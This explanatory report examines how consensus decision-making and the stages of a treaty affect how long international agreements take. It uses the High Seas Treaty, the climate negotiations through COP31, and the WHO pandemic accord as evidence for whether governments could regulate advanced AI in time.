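# Can consensus-based multilateral processes decide fast enough for advanced AI?

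## What is decision by consensus, and what counts as a decision?

Governments usually decide by consensus at the United Nations and in many other international bodies. The chair puts forward a text and asks whether any state objects. If none does, the chair declares the text adopted without a vote. The UN climate talks and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work this way, and World Health Organization members sought consensus on their pandemic accord. Treaties made in such bodies commonly take years to write and more years to take legal effect, while AI developers release new models every few months. If governments began negotiating rules today for a dangerous ability that AI systems do not yet have, would the rules be in place before the systems gained that ability?

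Any answer depends on how the body in question decides, and on which of a treaty's several stages one treats as the decision.

### Consensus, unanimity and majority

The UN has no authoritative definition of consensus, as its Office of Legal Affairs has repeatedly noted. Under the working definition, a body decides by consensus when it adopts a text without a formal objection or a vote. A delegation may dislike the text and still allow its adoption. This definition appears in a note collecting the office's opinions, written by the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law.

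In UN usage, a vote is unanimous if no state votes against, even if some abstain. In everyday speech, unanimity often means that every state votes yes. Majority voting needs only a set share of the votes. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, each member of the General Assembly has one vote, and important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Members that abstain count as not voting. If all 193 members attend and 60 abstain, 89 of the remaining 133 can carry an important decision against the other 44, whereas under consensus an objection from any one member would stop the text. If all 133 vote in favour, the decision is unanimous in the UN's sense, although 60 states withheld their support.

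A government may choose not to block a text it dislikes, partly because it loses little by letting the text through. It can still put its dissent on record. At UNCITRAL in 1987, France let the commission send a draft convention on international bills of exchange to the General Assembly by consensus, but asked for the report to record in full its view that the draft had shortcomings that would discourage states from joining. If the text is a treaty, the government also has a second, more important chance to refuse, because agreeing that a text is final does not commit anyone to obey it.

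Objecting can also backfire. In most UN bodies any member may demand a vote, and the Office of Legal Affairs treats an objection to consensus as equivalent to such a demand, so the objector may well lose the vote that follows. In the rare bodies whose rules allow decisions only by consensus, an objection blocks the decision, and any one participant can, in a phrase that UNCITRAL quotes, "hold the others to ransom". The final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, in March 2013, worked under a consensus rule, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. Some delegations argued that such a large majority amounted to consensus anyway. According to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, the president ruled that three objections meant there was no consensus, and the treaty's supporters had to take it to a vote in the General Assembly.

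A body can make a habit of consensus even when it is allowed to vote. UNCITRAL's members agreed in 1968 to seek consensus and to vote where they could not find it. By 2007 they had held only one formal vote, in 1978, in a dispute over when the secretariat should move to Vienna. When they failed to agree on parts of a draft convention in 1972, they put the disputed provisions in square brackets and left them to a later conference. Supporters of consensus argued that uniform trade law could not rest on texts that only a small majority had approved. Even in those early years, others complained that the commission could work considerably faster if it sent forward alternative texts instead of labouring over agreed ones. In 2022 the General Assembly's legal committee ended its session by approving fourteen texts without a vote, but some delegates were still concerned that consensus was impeding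 the development of international law, according to the United Nations' *Approving 14 Texts without Vote, Sixth Committee Concludes Session*.

### The stages of a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for how treaties come into being. The High Seas Treaty is a recent example of how these rules work in practice. It covers the nearly two-thirds of the ocean that lies beyond any country's jurisdiction.

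The process starts with a mandate, the formal decision that opens talks on an instrument and sets their scope and deadline. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly decided on 19 June 2015 to develop a binding agreement on the high seas, and created a preparatory committee that met four times in 2016 and 2017. A second resolution, of 24 December 2017, convened the negotiating conference. The Assembly aimed to produce the agreement "as soon as possible", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023). Negotiators finished in early March 2023, a little over five years after the second resolution.

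The next step is adoption, when the negotiating body fixes the final text. By default, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, however, the default is a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments that negotiate a treaty by consensus at a conference therefore do so by choice, since general treaty law does not require it. The high seas conference adopted its text by consensus, as Singapore's representative later told the United Nations General Assembly. Adoption came on 19 June 2023, more than three months after the bargaining had ended, because a working group first had to edit the draft, according to IISD's *In a triumph for multilateralism governments adopt high seas treaty* (2023).

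Adopting a treaty does not bind any state to it. States can then sign the treaty, but signing usually doesn't bind them to its terms either. If the treaty is subject to ratification, a signature expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that this extra step gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty needs.

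States can move faster by agreeing that signature alone makes a treaty binding, as they do for most routine bilateral treaties. They can also agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally while ratifications come in.

Entry into force is the date on which a treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Multilateral treaties typically require a set number of ratifications first, and some also require that particular kinds of state be among them. If a treaty has no such clause, every negotiating state must consent before it enters into force. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications, reached that number in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026. It had 100 parties by 23 September 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). States that have not joined have no duties under the treaty.

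Even then, much of what the treaty needs to operate is missing. The first Conference of the Parties (COP), the decision-making meeting of the treaty's members, opens in New York on 11 January 2027. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026), the COP must still establish the secretariat, write the terms of reference for the subsidiary bodies and decide how to activate the funds.

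### Two measures of duration

How long the High Seas Treaty took depends on the starting date. Besides the two resolutions, a third possible start is November 2004, when the General Assembly set up a first working group on the subject.

| Months counted from | To adoption (June 2023) | To entry into force (January 2026) | To the first COP (January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working group (November 2004) | 223 | 254 | 266 |
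| Decision to develop a binding agreement (June 2015) | 96 | 127 | 139 |
| Decision to convene the conference (December 2017) | 66 | 97 | 109 |

All nine figures are correct, so a critic of multilateral diplomacy can cite more than 22 years and a defender five and a half. IISD referred to nearly two decades of talks when it wrote about the treaty's adoption.

This report compares treaties using two measures. Time to adoption is the number of months from mandate to adoption, and time to force is the number of months from mandate to entry into force. For the High Seas Treaty, with the 2015 resolution as the mandate, these are 96 and 127 months. Counting from the mandate makes the negotiating bodies look faster, because it leaves out the years governments spend deciding whether to negotiate, more than a decade in this case. Counting from an earlier date would be worse, because almost any subject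 has some earlier meeting that could serve as the start.

The time to adoption and the time to entry into force can differ widely. In December 1966, after the UN's International Law Commission had spent years preparing a draft, the General Assembly passed the first resolution convening the Vienna conference on the law of treaties. The conference adopted its convention 30 months later, in May 1969, but the convention did not enter into force until January 1980, 158 months after the resolution. A related convention on treaties involving international organisations, adopted in 1986, had still not entered into force when the United Nations Treaty Collection published its guide in 1999.

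A consensus rule applies while states are negotiating and adopting a text. Each state then decides whether to ratify it, and no other government can veto that decision. For the Vienna Convention, 128 of the 158 months came after adoption; for the High Seas Treaty, 31 of the 127 did. A different decision rule could have directly shortened only the time before adoption, although governments may also ratify a text sooner if more of them have accepted it.

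### Binding and non-binding results

International bodies adopt many texts that never go through ratification. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Whether a text is a treaty therefore depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives the example of two declarations: the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration is a statement of aspirations. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to avoid binding themselves.

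The General Assembly or a COP adopts decisions and resolutions under powers that its members have already granted, and their legal force depends on those powers. According to the legal opinion that UNCITRAL reproduces, a decision adopted by consensus, without a vote, is as binding as one put to a vote. Voluntary commitments, in which governments or companies announce what they intend to do, create no legal duty, though they may carry political weight.

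Non-binding texts can be quick because they need no ratification and immediately take whatever effect they will have. A declaration that took 12 months is therefore hard to compare with a treaty that took 127 months. They are different kinds of text, and only the treaty has a time to entry into force.

Binding instruments raise a similar difficulty. Some are framework conventions, treaties that set aims and institutions and leave specific duties to later protocols or annexes. Governments adopted one for the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, with its substantive obligations, in 1987. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, such protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster. But if we measure the time to a decision only up to the framework convention, we count a binding outcome before states have taken on the duties that the talks were about. The WHO's pandemic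 accord raises the same problem because governments adopted it with an annex still unfinished.

### What "fast enough" could mean

For AI, the deadline is a capability milestone, meaning a defined level of AI ability whose arrival date people try to forecast, such as the ability to automate AI research. An agreement could meet this deadline in at least three senses: governments might have adopted the text, the treaty might be in force, or inspectors might already be checking whether the parties comply.

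If the AI treaty kept exactly to the High Seas Treaty's timetable and a milestone arrived ten years after the mandate, the negotiation would pass the first test, because governments would have had an adopted text for two years. It would fail the other two, because the treaty would still be seven months from entering into force and its first COP would be more than a year and a half away.

The adoption standard is the easiest to meet, and it has some merit. National legislatures can copy an agreed text before it binds anyone, signatories must already refrain from defeating its purpose, and some of the rules may apply provisionally before the text enters into force. But all of this depends on governments being willing to act early, and a state that has neither signed nor ratified remains legally free to ignore the text.

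A treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, but only for its parties. Sixty states without an AI industry could bring a treaty into force and leave every leading developer outside it. Drafters could prevent this by requiring ratification by the states that host the largest developers, but each of those states could then delay the treaty for everyone, even without a consensus rule.

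Inspection is the most demanding standard. It requires an organisation with staff, money, technical methods and permission to enter the relevant sites, and parties may have to negotiate several of those after the treaty is in force. Inspection matters less if the treaty prohibits something outsiders can see, because a legal duty may then be enough to start with. But if a government or company could train a forbidden system unnoticed, rivals have little reason to hold back until someone can check.

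## How long have the climate negotiations taken?

Governments have brought three climate treaties into force since 1990: the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They negotiated the convention in 17 months. Each later treaty took longer to adopt, and Kyoto took almost ten years to enter into force. The table also includes an amendment that extended Kyoto, a failed negotiation, and the "rulebook" for carrying out the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted as decisions and did not have to ratify.

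| Negotiation | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Time to adoption (months) | Time to force (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 17 | 39 |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 32 | 118 |
| Doha Amendment to Kyoto | December 2005 | December 2012 | December 2020 | 84 | 180 |
| Bali to Copenhagen | December 2007 | None; deadline missed in December 2009 | None | None after 24 | None |
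| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 48 | 59 |
| Paris rulebook | December 2015 | Most rules December 2018; carbon markets November 2021 | Not applicable | 36 and 71 | Not applicable |

All three treaties were quicker than the High Seas Treaty on both measures. But they required very different things of the states that joined them, and the durations mean little without considering those differences.

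### What each treaty required

The General Assembly opened the talks in December 1990 and wanted a convention ready for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The negotiators finished less than a month before the summit, partly because they left out the hardest question, binding emissions targets. European governments wanted industrialised countries to commit to holding their carbon dioxide emissions at the 1990 level by 2000, but the United States refused. The final text mentions the 1990 level as an aim, in wording so indirect that nobody could easily accuse a state of breaching it. The parties did accept duties to report their emissions, make plans and keep meeting. Fifty ratifications, from any states, were enough to bring the convention into force.

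Governments took 17 months to agree on a framework convention. They adopted the first binding limits on emissions in December 1997, 84 months after the original mandate, and those limits took legal effect 170 months after the mandate.

The Kyoto Protocol set the limits. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate new commitments for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. Each industrialised country then negotiated its own target, from 8% below its 1990 emissions for the European Community to 10% above for Iceland. In July 1997, five months before the talks ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a protocol with new commitments only for industrialised countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

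The American withdrawal mattered to everyone else because of Kyoto's ratification threshold. To take effect, the protocol needed 55 parties to ratify it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had emitted 36.1% of the group's total and Russia 17.4%. Once the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, because the other industrialised countries together accounted for only 46.5%.

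So Russia had a veto over the protocol's entry into force. The protocol reached the required 55 parties in May 2002, but Russia did not ratify it until November 2004, some months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force 90 days later. Of the 118 months the process took, 86 came after adoption. Russia caused only part of that delay. Governments had left the rules for carbon trading and for counting forests until after adoption, and many waited for those rules before they ratified. They finished the rules only in November 2001, after talks in The Hague had collapsed the year before.

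The Doha Amendment is the clearest example of a climate agreement taking effect too late. It set a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020, but needed acceptance by 144 states, three-quarters of Kyoto's parties, to enter into force. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The EU and some other governments had already implemented their targets before they were legally bound to, but the amendment put no legal pressure on the others while it could have made a difference.

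Governments had meanwhile tried to negotiate a broader successor. In Bali in December 2007, they gave themselves two years to reach an "agreed outcome", and left open whether that meant a treaty. In Copenhagen two years later, the leaders of fewer than 30 countries wrote a short accord in the final hours of the conference. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others refused to accept it, so the COP "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, the chair overrode Bolivia's objection and the COP adopted much of the accord's content.

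The next mandate, adopted in Durban in December 2011, called for an agreement with legal force that would apply to every party, to be concluded by 2015 and take effect from 2020. Governments met the deadline, largely because the Paris Agreement lets each state write its own climate plan. Each state is legally required to prepare the plan, submit it and report on progress, but not to achieve the target in it. On the last day in Paris, the United States found that the text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, where it had expected "should". The organisers corrected the word before adoption. Because the agreement set no binding emission targets, President Obama could join without asking the Senate.

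The Paris Agreement also had a double threshold of 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but this time the drafters counted all countries' emissions, and China and the United States joined together in September 2016. It entered into force 11 months after adoption, more than three years before its planned start.

The Paris figure of 48 months starts at Durban, so it leaves out the failed attempt at Copenhagen. If the count starts at Bali, governments took 96 months to adopt the agreement and 107 to bring it into force. Either starting point is defensible. Durban set a new mandate with different terms, but the idea of national pledges came largely from the Copenhagen Accord, and governments might not have settled on it without failing first. Anyone who uses 48 months to plan a new negotiation assumes that the first attempt will succeed.

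The Paris Agreement was also not ready to operate when it entered into force. Governments took three years to write most of the rulebook, which they adopted in Katowice in December 2018. They failed to agree on rules for carbon markets there and again in Madrid in 2019, then settled the main ones in Glasgow in November 2021 and some technical parts only in November 2024. The first progress reports under the new common format were due at the end of 2024, 156 months after the Durban mandate. Expert teams review those reports, but the agreement has no inspectors.

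### Why the COP cannot vote

The convention requires the COP to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. When the first COP met in 1995, the draft rules included rule 42 on voting, with competing versions in square brackets. Under one version, a two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance once the parties had exhausted every effort at consensus. Another required consensus for all such matters. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting, and some industrialised countries wanted to keep consensus for decisions about money.

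The parties have never agreed on a general voting rule. At each COP they apply the draft rules except rule 42, which makes consensus the default. A state that prefers consensus can preserve it by objecting to a voting rule.

The one way around this is to amend the convention, which three-quarters of the parties present and voting can do as a last resort. Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to use that provision in 2011. They proposed letting the COP vote when all efforts at consensus had failed, by amending Article 7 (the COP's powers, including the consensus requirement for its rules) and Article 18 (voting rights). In principle, no single state could veto the change.

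Fifteen years after Papua New Guinea and Mexico made the proposal, the COP has not voted on it. The proposal first has to get onto the agenda, which the parties adopt by consensus. On 9 November 2026, the opening day of COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, they once again held the item "in abeyance", so it remains pending but is not discussed, according to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting reform. Even if a vote succeeded, the amendment would enter into force only after three-quarters of the parties had ratified it, and it would bind only those that did, so a COP could have some members under a voting rule and others outside it.

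Delegates did discuss voting three days later, at a consultation that Goodfellow describes using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily report. Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, wanted a working group to examine the voting options. The Arab Group opposed the idea and insisted that consensus was the only way forward. The Environmental Integrity Group, a bloc that includes Mexico and Switzerland, proposed adopting the draft rules, including the voting rule, as part of a wider reform. Even this proposal had a two-year timetable, with ministers reporting to COP32 in November 2027 and changes beginning with COP33 in November 2028.

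The agenda also had an item on "decision-making in the UNFCCC process" (the UNFCCC is the framework convention). Russia had obtained this item in 2013 for nearly the opposite reason, after the chair in Doha declared decisions adopted while Russia was trying to object. To get the matter discussed, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had first blocked the agenda of one of the convention's subsidiary bodies, which lost most of a two-week session. In Antalya the parties failed to agree on this item as well. According to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), draft rule 16 then applied, which automatically moves unfinished items to the next session.

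### COP31 and the Antalya Pact

Turkey and Australia shared the presidency of COP31. Turkey presided formally, while Australia ran the negotiations and drafted the texts. Their main aim was a "cover decision" they called the Antalya Pact. A cover decision is a political statement that sums up a conference, and a presidency can choose whether to propose one.

The final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and acknowledged that temperatures would exceed it in the coming years. It also set an ambition to raise electricity's share of the energy consumers use to 35% by 2035, and to capture billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). It referred to the transition away from fossil fuels, which governments had endorsed in Dubai in 2023, only by recalling the whole Dubai decision.

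On Sunday 22 November, nearly two days after COP31 should have ended, its president, Murat Kurum, put the text to the closing plenary. Several delegations objected. Kurum told them, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text" (杨, 2026, *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact*), and declared the decisions not adopted.

The objectors were mostly governments that wanted stronger climate action. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) names the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) lists Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize, the EU, the UK and Norway. *Dette skjedde på COP31* (Øvrebø, 2026) instead puts the UK among the states that criticised the draft and said there was no consensus in the room. This difference did not affect the outcome.

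Their reasons partly overlapped. The EU said the text neither reflected climate science nor acknowledged the role of fossil fuels, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026). Vanuatu would not accept warming beyond 1.5°C without a credible route back below it, and Belize said the text took countries further from that limit. The Marshall Islands argued that the draft's response to overshoot would help oil and gas, so restoring the missing words would not have satisfied it.

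Oil producers had used the same power earlier, while the presidency was still drafting. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, later said that the EU and others insisted on the fossil fuel wording, while Saudi Arabia replied that "these words must be out" (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #7*, 2026). Negotiators from several regions said Saudi resistance was the main reason a COP had ended without a political agreement for the first time since 2009, and complained that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while others struggled to get a meeting (Volcovici and McFarlane, *Saudi Arabia’s influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*, 2026). The Turkish presidency denied giving any country preferential treatment (MarineLink, *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse*, 2026).

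Oil producers never had to object in the plenary, because the presidency had already removed the wording they opposed. OPEC's secretary general could therefore point out that they were willing to accept the final text. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for threatening to walk out over fossil fuels when many developing countries were prepared to adopt the pact despite its weak finance provisions. They were writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often defends developing countries' positions in the talks. A record of formal objections would support their account, but it would not show what the presidency had cut from earlier drafts to avoid an objection.

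It is unclear which side had the majority. Supporters of naming the transition away from fossil fuels said that around 130 countries backed their proposal. Chatterjee and Kung answer that the groups opposing it included more than 100 developing countries. The convention has fewer than 200 parties, so some states must appear in both counts, perhaps because they disagreed with their own bloc. If 130 countries did back the proposal, it would have won easily under simple majority voting but been close to the threshold under the two-thirds version of rule 42.

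Panama wanted to settle such disputes by simple majority. Days before COP31 ended, it sent the presidency a letter with eight demands, including a cap on global oil production and majority decisions when consensus was impossible. Carbon Brief's *Panama will ‘formally object to’ COP31 outcome* (2026) calls the move highly unusual. Panama threatened to object to any decision that failed to reform the rules, using the veto it wanted to abolish. It cited the General Assembly as its model, although the Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for important questions. Panama later objected to the pact, and its environment ministry asked for the official report to record the objection, according to Newsroom Panama's *COP31 Agreement Blocked by Panama for Turning its Back on Science* (2026).

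It evidently did not carry out the threat in full, because the same plenary adopted many other decisions. The parties agreed on a mechanism to help workers and communities as economies become cleaner, and on support for countries struck by climate disasters. Carbon Brief describes both outcomes as fairly limited or procedural. The parties also set up an expert group on measuring adaptation and gave the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, 5% of the revenue from a new UN carbon market. They could not agree on a programme for cutting emissions faster or on guidance for national climate plans, and both items moved to the next session along with the item on decision-making.

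The collapse is limited evidence about treaty-making because the pact was an optional political statement, no treaty depended on it, and the Paris Agreement remains in force. But the collapse does show how hard it is for governments to agree on fossil fuels, even when they are not negotiating a new treaty.

Within two days, the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, announced that the EU would propose changes to how the COP takes decisions. He told the Financial Times that a small minority was hijacking the process, according to News.at's *Nach Scheitern will EU-Kommissar Klimagipfel-Regeln ändern* (2026). But the EU had itself just helped block a text that many others would have accepted. According to Øvrebø, Hoekstra conceded that reform of the voting rules would be hard to pass. Talks on reforming the process resume in Bonn in June 2027.

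## How long has the WHO pandemic accord taken?

Governments opened talks on a WHO pandemic agreement in December 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. They adopted the text 41 months later, in May 2025, but put off the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which covers sharing pathogens and the products made from them. They have still not finished the annex, and no state can sign the agreement until they do.

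The pandemic talks are a better guide than the climate talks to how fast a consensus-based body moves after a shock. Climate harm builds up over decades, but the pandemic talks followed a sudden disaster that had hit every government involved. A serious AI accident might put governments in a similar position.

### From mandate to adoption

Governments took 21 months to start negotiating, even with a pandemic under way. The WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020. Leaders from several regions backed a binding treaty a year later, according to The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, authorized negotiations in December 2021 and asked for a result by May 2024.

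The negotiators missed that deadline. The WHO report on their work records that they "did not reach consensus on the text", and the Assembly gave them up to another year. By February 2025 many articles were still open, and the United States, which was leaving the WHO, had stopped attending. According to *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025), some observers thought the US absence and the pressure on health budgets may have made the remaining delegations more constructive.

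The last dispute was over technology transfer. Some countries wanted ways to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how in a crisis, while others would accept only voluntary sharing. Negotiators failed to settle it in a session of more than 24 hours. In the early hours of 16 April 2025, they agreed on a footnote under which transfer "as mutually agreed" means transfer that is "willingly undertaken".

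The Assembly could have voted on the text at any point, because the WHO's constitution lets it adopt treaties by a two-thirds majority, as Buder notes in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Slovakia forced a vote in committee on 19 May. The committee approved the text by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions, including Slovakia, Russia, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement*. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

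### Why no state can sign it yet

The agreement contains only the principles of the PABS system. Governments left out the details of how it would work so they could reach a deal, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). They asked a new working group, open to all members, to settle those details in an annex by May 2026. The group missed that deadline too, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027.

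States can sign the agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the annex (WHO 2025, Article 31). The agreement enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, and its first Conference of the Parties must meet within a year of entry into force.

The Paris Agreement, by contrast, entered into force two years before governments had written most of its rulebook. Tying the pandemic agreement to its annex protects countries that supply pathogens, because wealthier states cannot bring the rest of the treaty into force and then lose interest in sharing vaccines. But it also means a dispute over the annex holds up the rest of the agreement, including the articles on prevention and supply chains.

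The agreement's total time from mandate to entry into force is therefore unknown. By December 2026, 60 months had passed. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification goes as quickly as it did for the Paris Agreement, the total will be 76 months. If ratification instead takes as long as it did for the High Seas Treaty, which also needed 60 parties, the agreement will enter into force around the end of 2029, about 96 months after its mandate.

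Even then, the accord would not bind the United States, home to several of the largest drug makers. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, told the Assembly in 2025 that "we're not going to participate in that", according to UN Geneva (2025).

### What the annex dispute is about

To develop a vaccine, drug or test for a new disease, a company needs the pathogen or its genetic sequence. The sequence is often enough to start. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine makers started work within days, without waiting for a sample from China.

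Many countries where new pathogens emerge have no large drug industry. They want a guarantee that they will receive some of the products made from the samples and sequences they share. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu viruses from the WHO as leverage, because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. In response, WHO members spent four years negotiating a sharing system for influenza viruses.

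Countries with large drug makers, and the companies themselves, want samples and sequences to reach laboratories quickly and with few conditions. In its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026), IFPMA, the drug makers' international association, complained of a shift away from open access in recent outbreaks and warned that this shift could harm the scientific response.

The agreement settles part of this bargain. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it produces them. It must donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of that share for the WHO at affordable prices. But the agreement leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex, along with what a company must sign before it receives a pathogen or sequence.

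Governments disagree about almost every step that would follow if a laboratory found an unknown virus in bats. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Third World Network report on the September 2026 round, describes these disagreements, drawing on conversations with delegates.

1. The annex must say whether the system covers the virus. Governments broadly accept a list of known pathogens plus criteria for new ones. Most developed countries want a definition "including" these, which leaves room for others. Many developing countries want "comprised of", so that they know exactly what they have agreed to share.
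2. The country may have to report the virus. Many governments, especially in developed countries, want it to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, because a virus in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.
3. The country then shares samples and sequences through designated bodies, with a permanent identifier attached so that others can trace their use. Governments largely agree on this procedure but not on whether to make it a legal duty.
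4. The country expects something in return. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency, but will not promise health products until there is a pandemic. One developing country's delegate said that without earlier benefits it could not accept a duty to share.

Each side therefore makes its obligations depend on the other's. Governments struggle to agree on one clause at a time when they cannot judge what they are giving until they know what they will get.

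### The African and European models

In July 2026 the Africa Group and the EU each proposed a design for the whole system. Buder found that both proposals include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts. They differ over where samples and data are held, on what terms others can use them, and when a user's obligations begin.

*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes Africa's proposed "federated" model, in which samples and data would stay with the country or a regional centre. A user would register once with a central catalogue, which would pass each request to the centre holding the data. The analysis would run there, and only the results would leave. A manufacturer would also have to accept the centre's access agreement and sign a contract with the WHO, promising to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost.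 The EU and others have warned that such controls could slow research. According to the African proposal, however, a European genome project already works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

The EU's "hybrid" model is based on the fact that countries already share sequences through many channels and will continue to. Samples would go through the WHO's laboratory network. Users would have binding obligations that vary with the type of user and the seriousness of the emergency. Countries could also share material outside the system on terms they negotiate themselves (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*).

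These outside channels are the central problem because a company that can download a sequence anonymously from an open database has little reason to sign a contract that commits it to giving away vaccines. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network told Cullinan that the hybrid model therefore breaks the agreement's promise to put access and benefits on an equal footing. Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel that campaigns for stronger pandemic rules, thinks the model fits how scientists behave and could bring in more benefits, provided the obligations are enforceable and the data traceable.

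The federated model doesn't fully solve this problem either. Once a virus has crossed a few borders, several countries can sequence it, and one of them may publish the result. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, concludes that control over pathogens gives governments unreliable leverage. Love would instead attach the obligation to the product, so a company would need a contract with the WHO before it could register or sell a pandemic vaccine. Nobody would then have to prove which sample or sequence the company had used.

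Love's proposal is simpler, but it relies on governments with large markets enforcing the condition. A small country that desperately needs a vaccine can hardly threaten to keep it out.

### The November 2026 round

The working group's ninth meeting ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. On the first day Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars" and asked the meeting to discuss the federated model (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, responded to the argument that companies can find sequences elsewhere by saying that countries would share quickly and confidently when they could see what they would get in return.

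The round ended without an agreement. Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil, one of the two chairs, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The other chair, Anne-Claire Amprou of France, called the talks remarkably constructive. Nunes had also reported meaningful progress in July, so the chairs' optimism is weak evidence that the group will finish on time. The group plans further rounds in January, February and March 2027.

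Amprou had helped lead the talks on the main agreement and returned for the annex. Others have left, including Madeleine Heywood, a vice-chair from Australia. When she stepped down in July, she told colleagues that her baby had been six months old when the talks started and was now five and a half years old. Amprou considers this turnover a danger because long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who know the subject, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

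### The faster track in the same body

Over the same years, the WHO's members negotiated changes to another binding text, the International Health Regulations, which require countries to detect outbreaks and report them to the WHO. The Assembly set up a working group on the changes in May 2022, and governments proposed more than 300. The Assembly adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, at the same meeting where the pandemic agreement had been due.

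| | Pandemic Agreement | Amendments to the International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | December 2021 | May 2022 |
| First deadline | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Adoption | 20 May 2025, without the PABS annex | 1 June 2024 |
| How a state becomes bound | It ratifies, once the annex is adopted | It does not opt out by 19 July 2025 |
| Entry into force | Not yet; needs the annex and 60 ratifications | 19 September 2025 |
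| Time to adoption (months) | 41 | 25 |
| Time to force (months) | Unknown; 60 so far | 40 |

The amendments took effect by tacit acceptance, which binds every party that does not object in time. The WHO formally notified governments, which had ten months to reject the changes or enter reservations, on 19 September 2024, according to UK Parliament records. The Assembly had shortened this procedure in 2022, and under the old rules the amendments would have taken effect a year later.

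Tacit acceptance explains the short wait after adoption. But governments also adopted the amendments almost a year before the agreement, although they sought consensus on both texts and the two groups of negotiators held joint sessions. That gap probably had more to do with subject matter than procedure. The amendments improved an existing system and dealt mainly with what governments must do when they detect a threat. The agreement had to create new institutions and settle what private companies would give away, a question that involved much more money.

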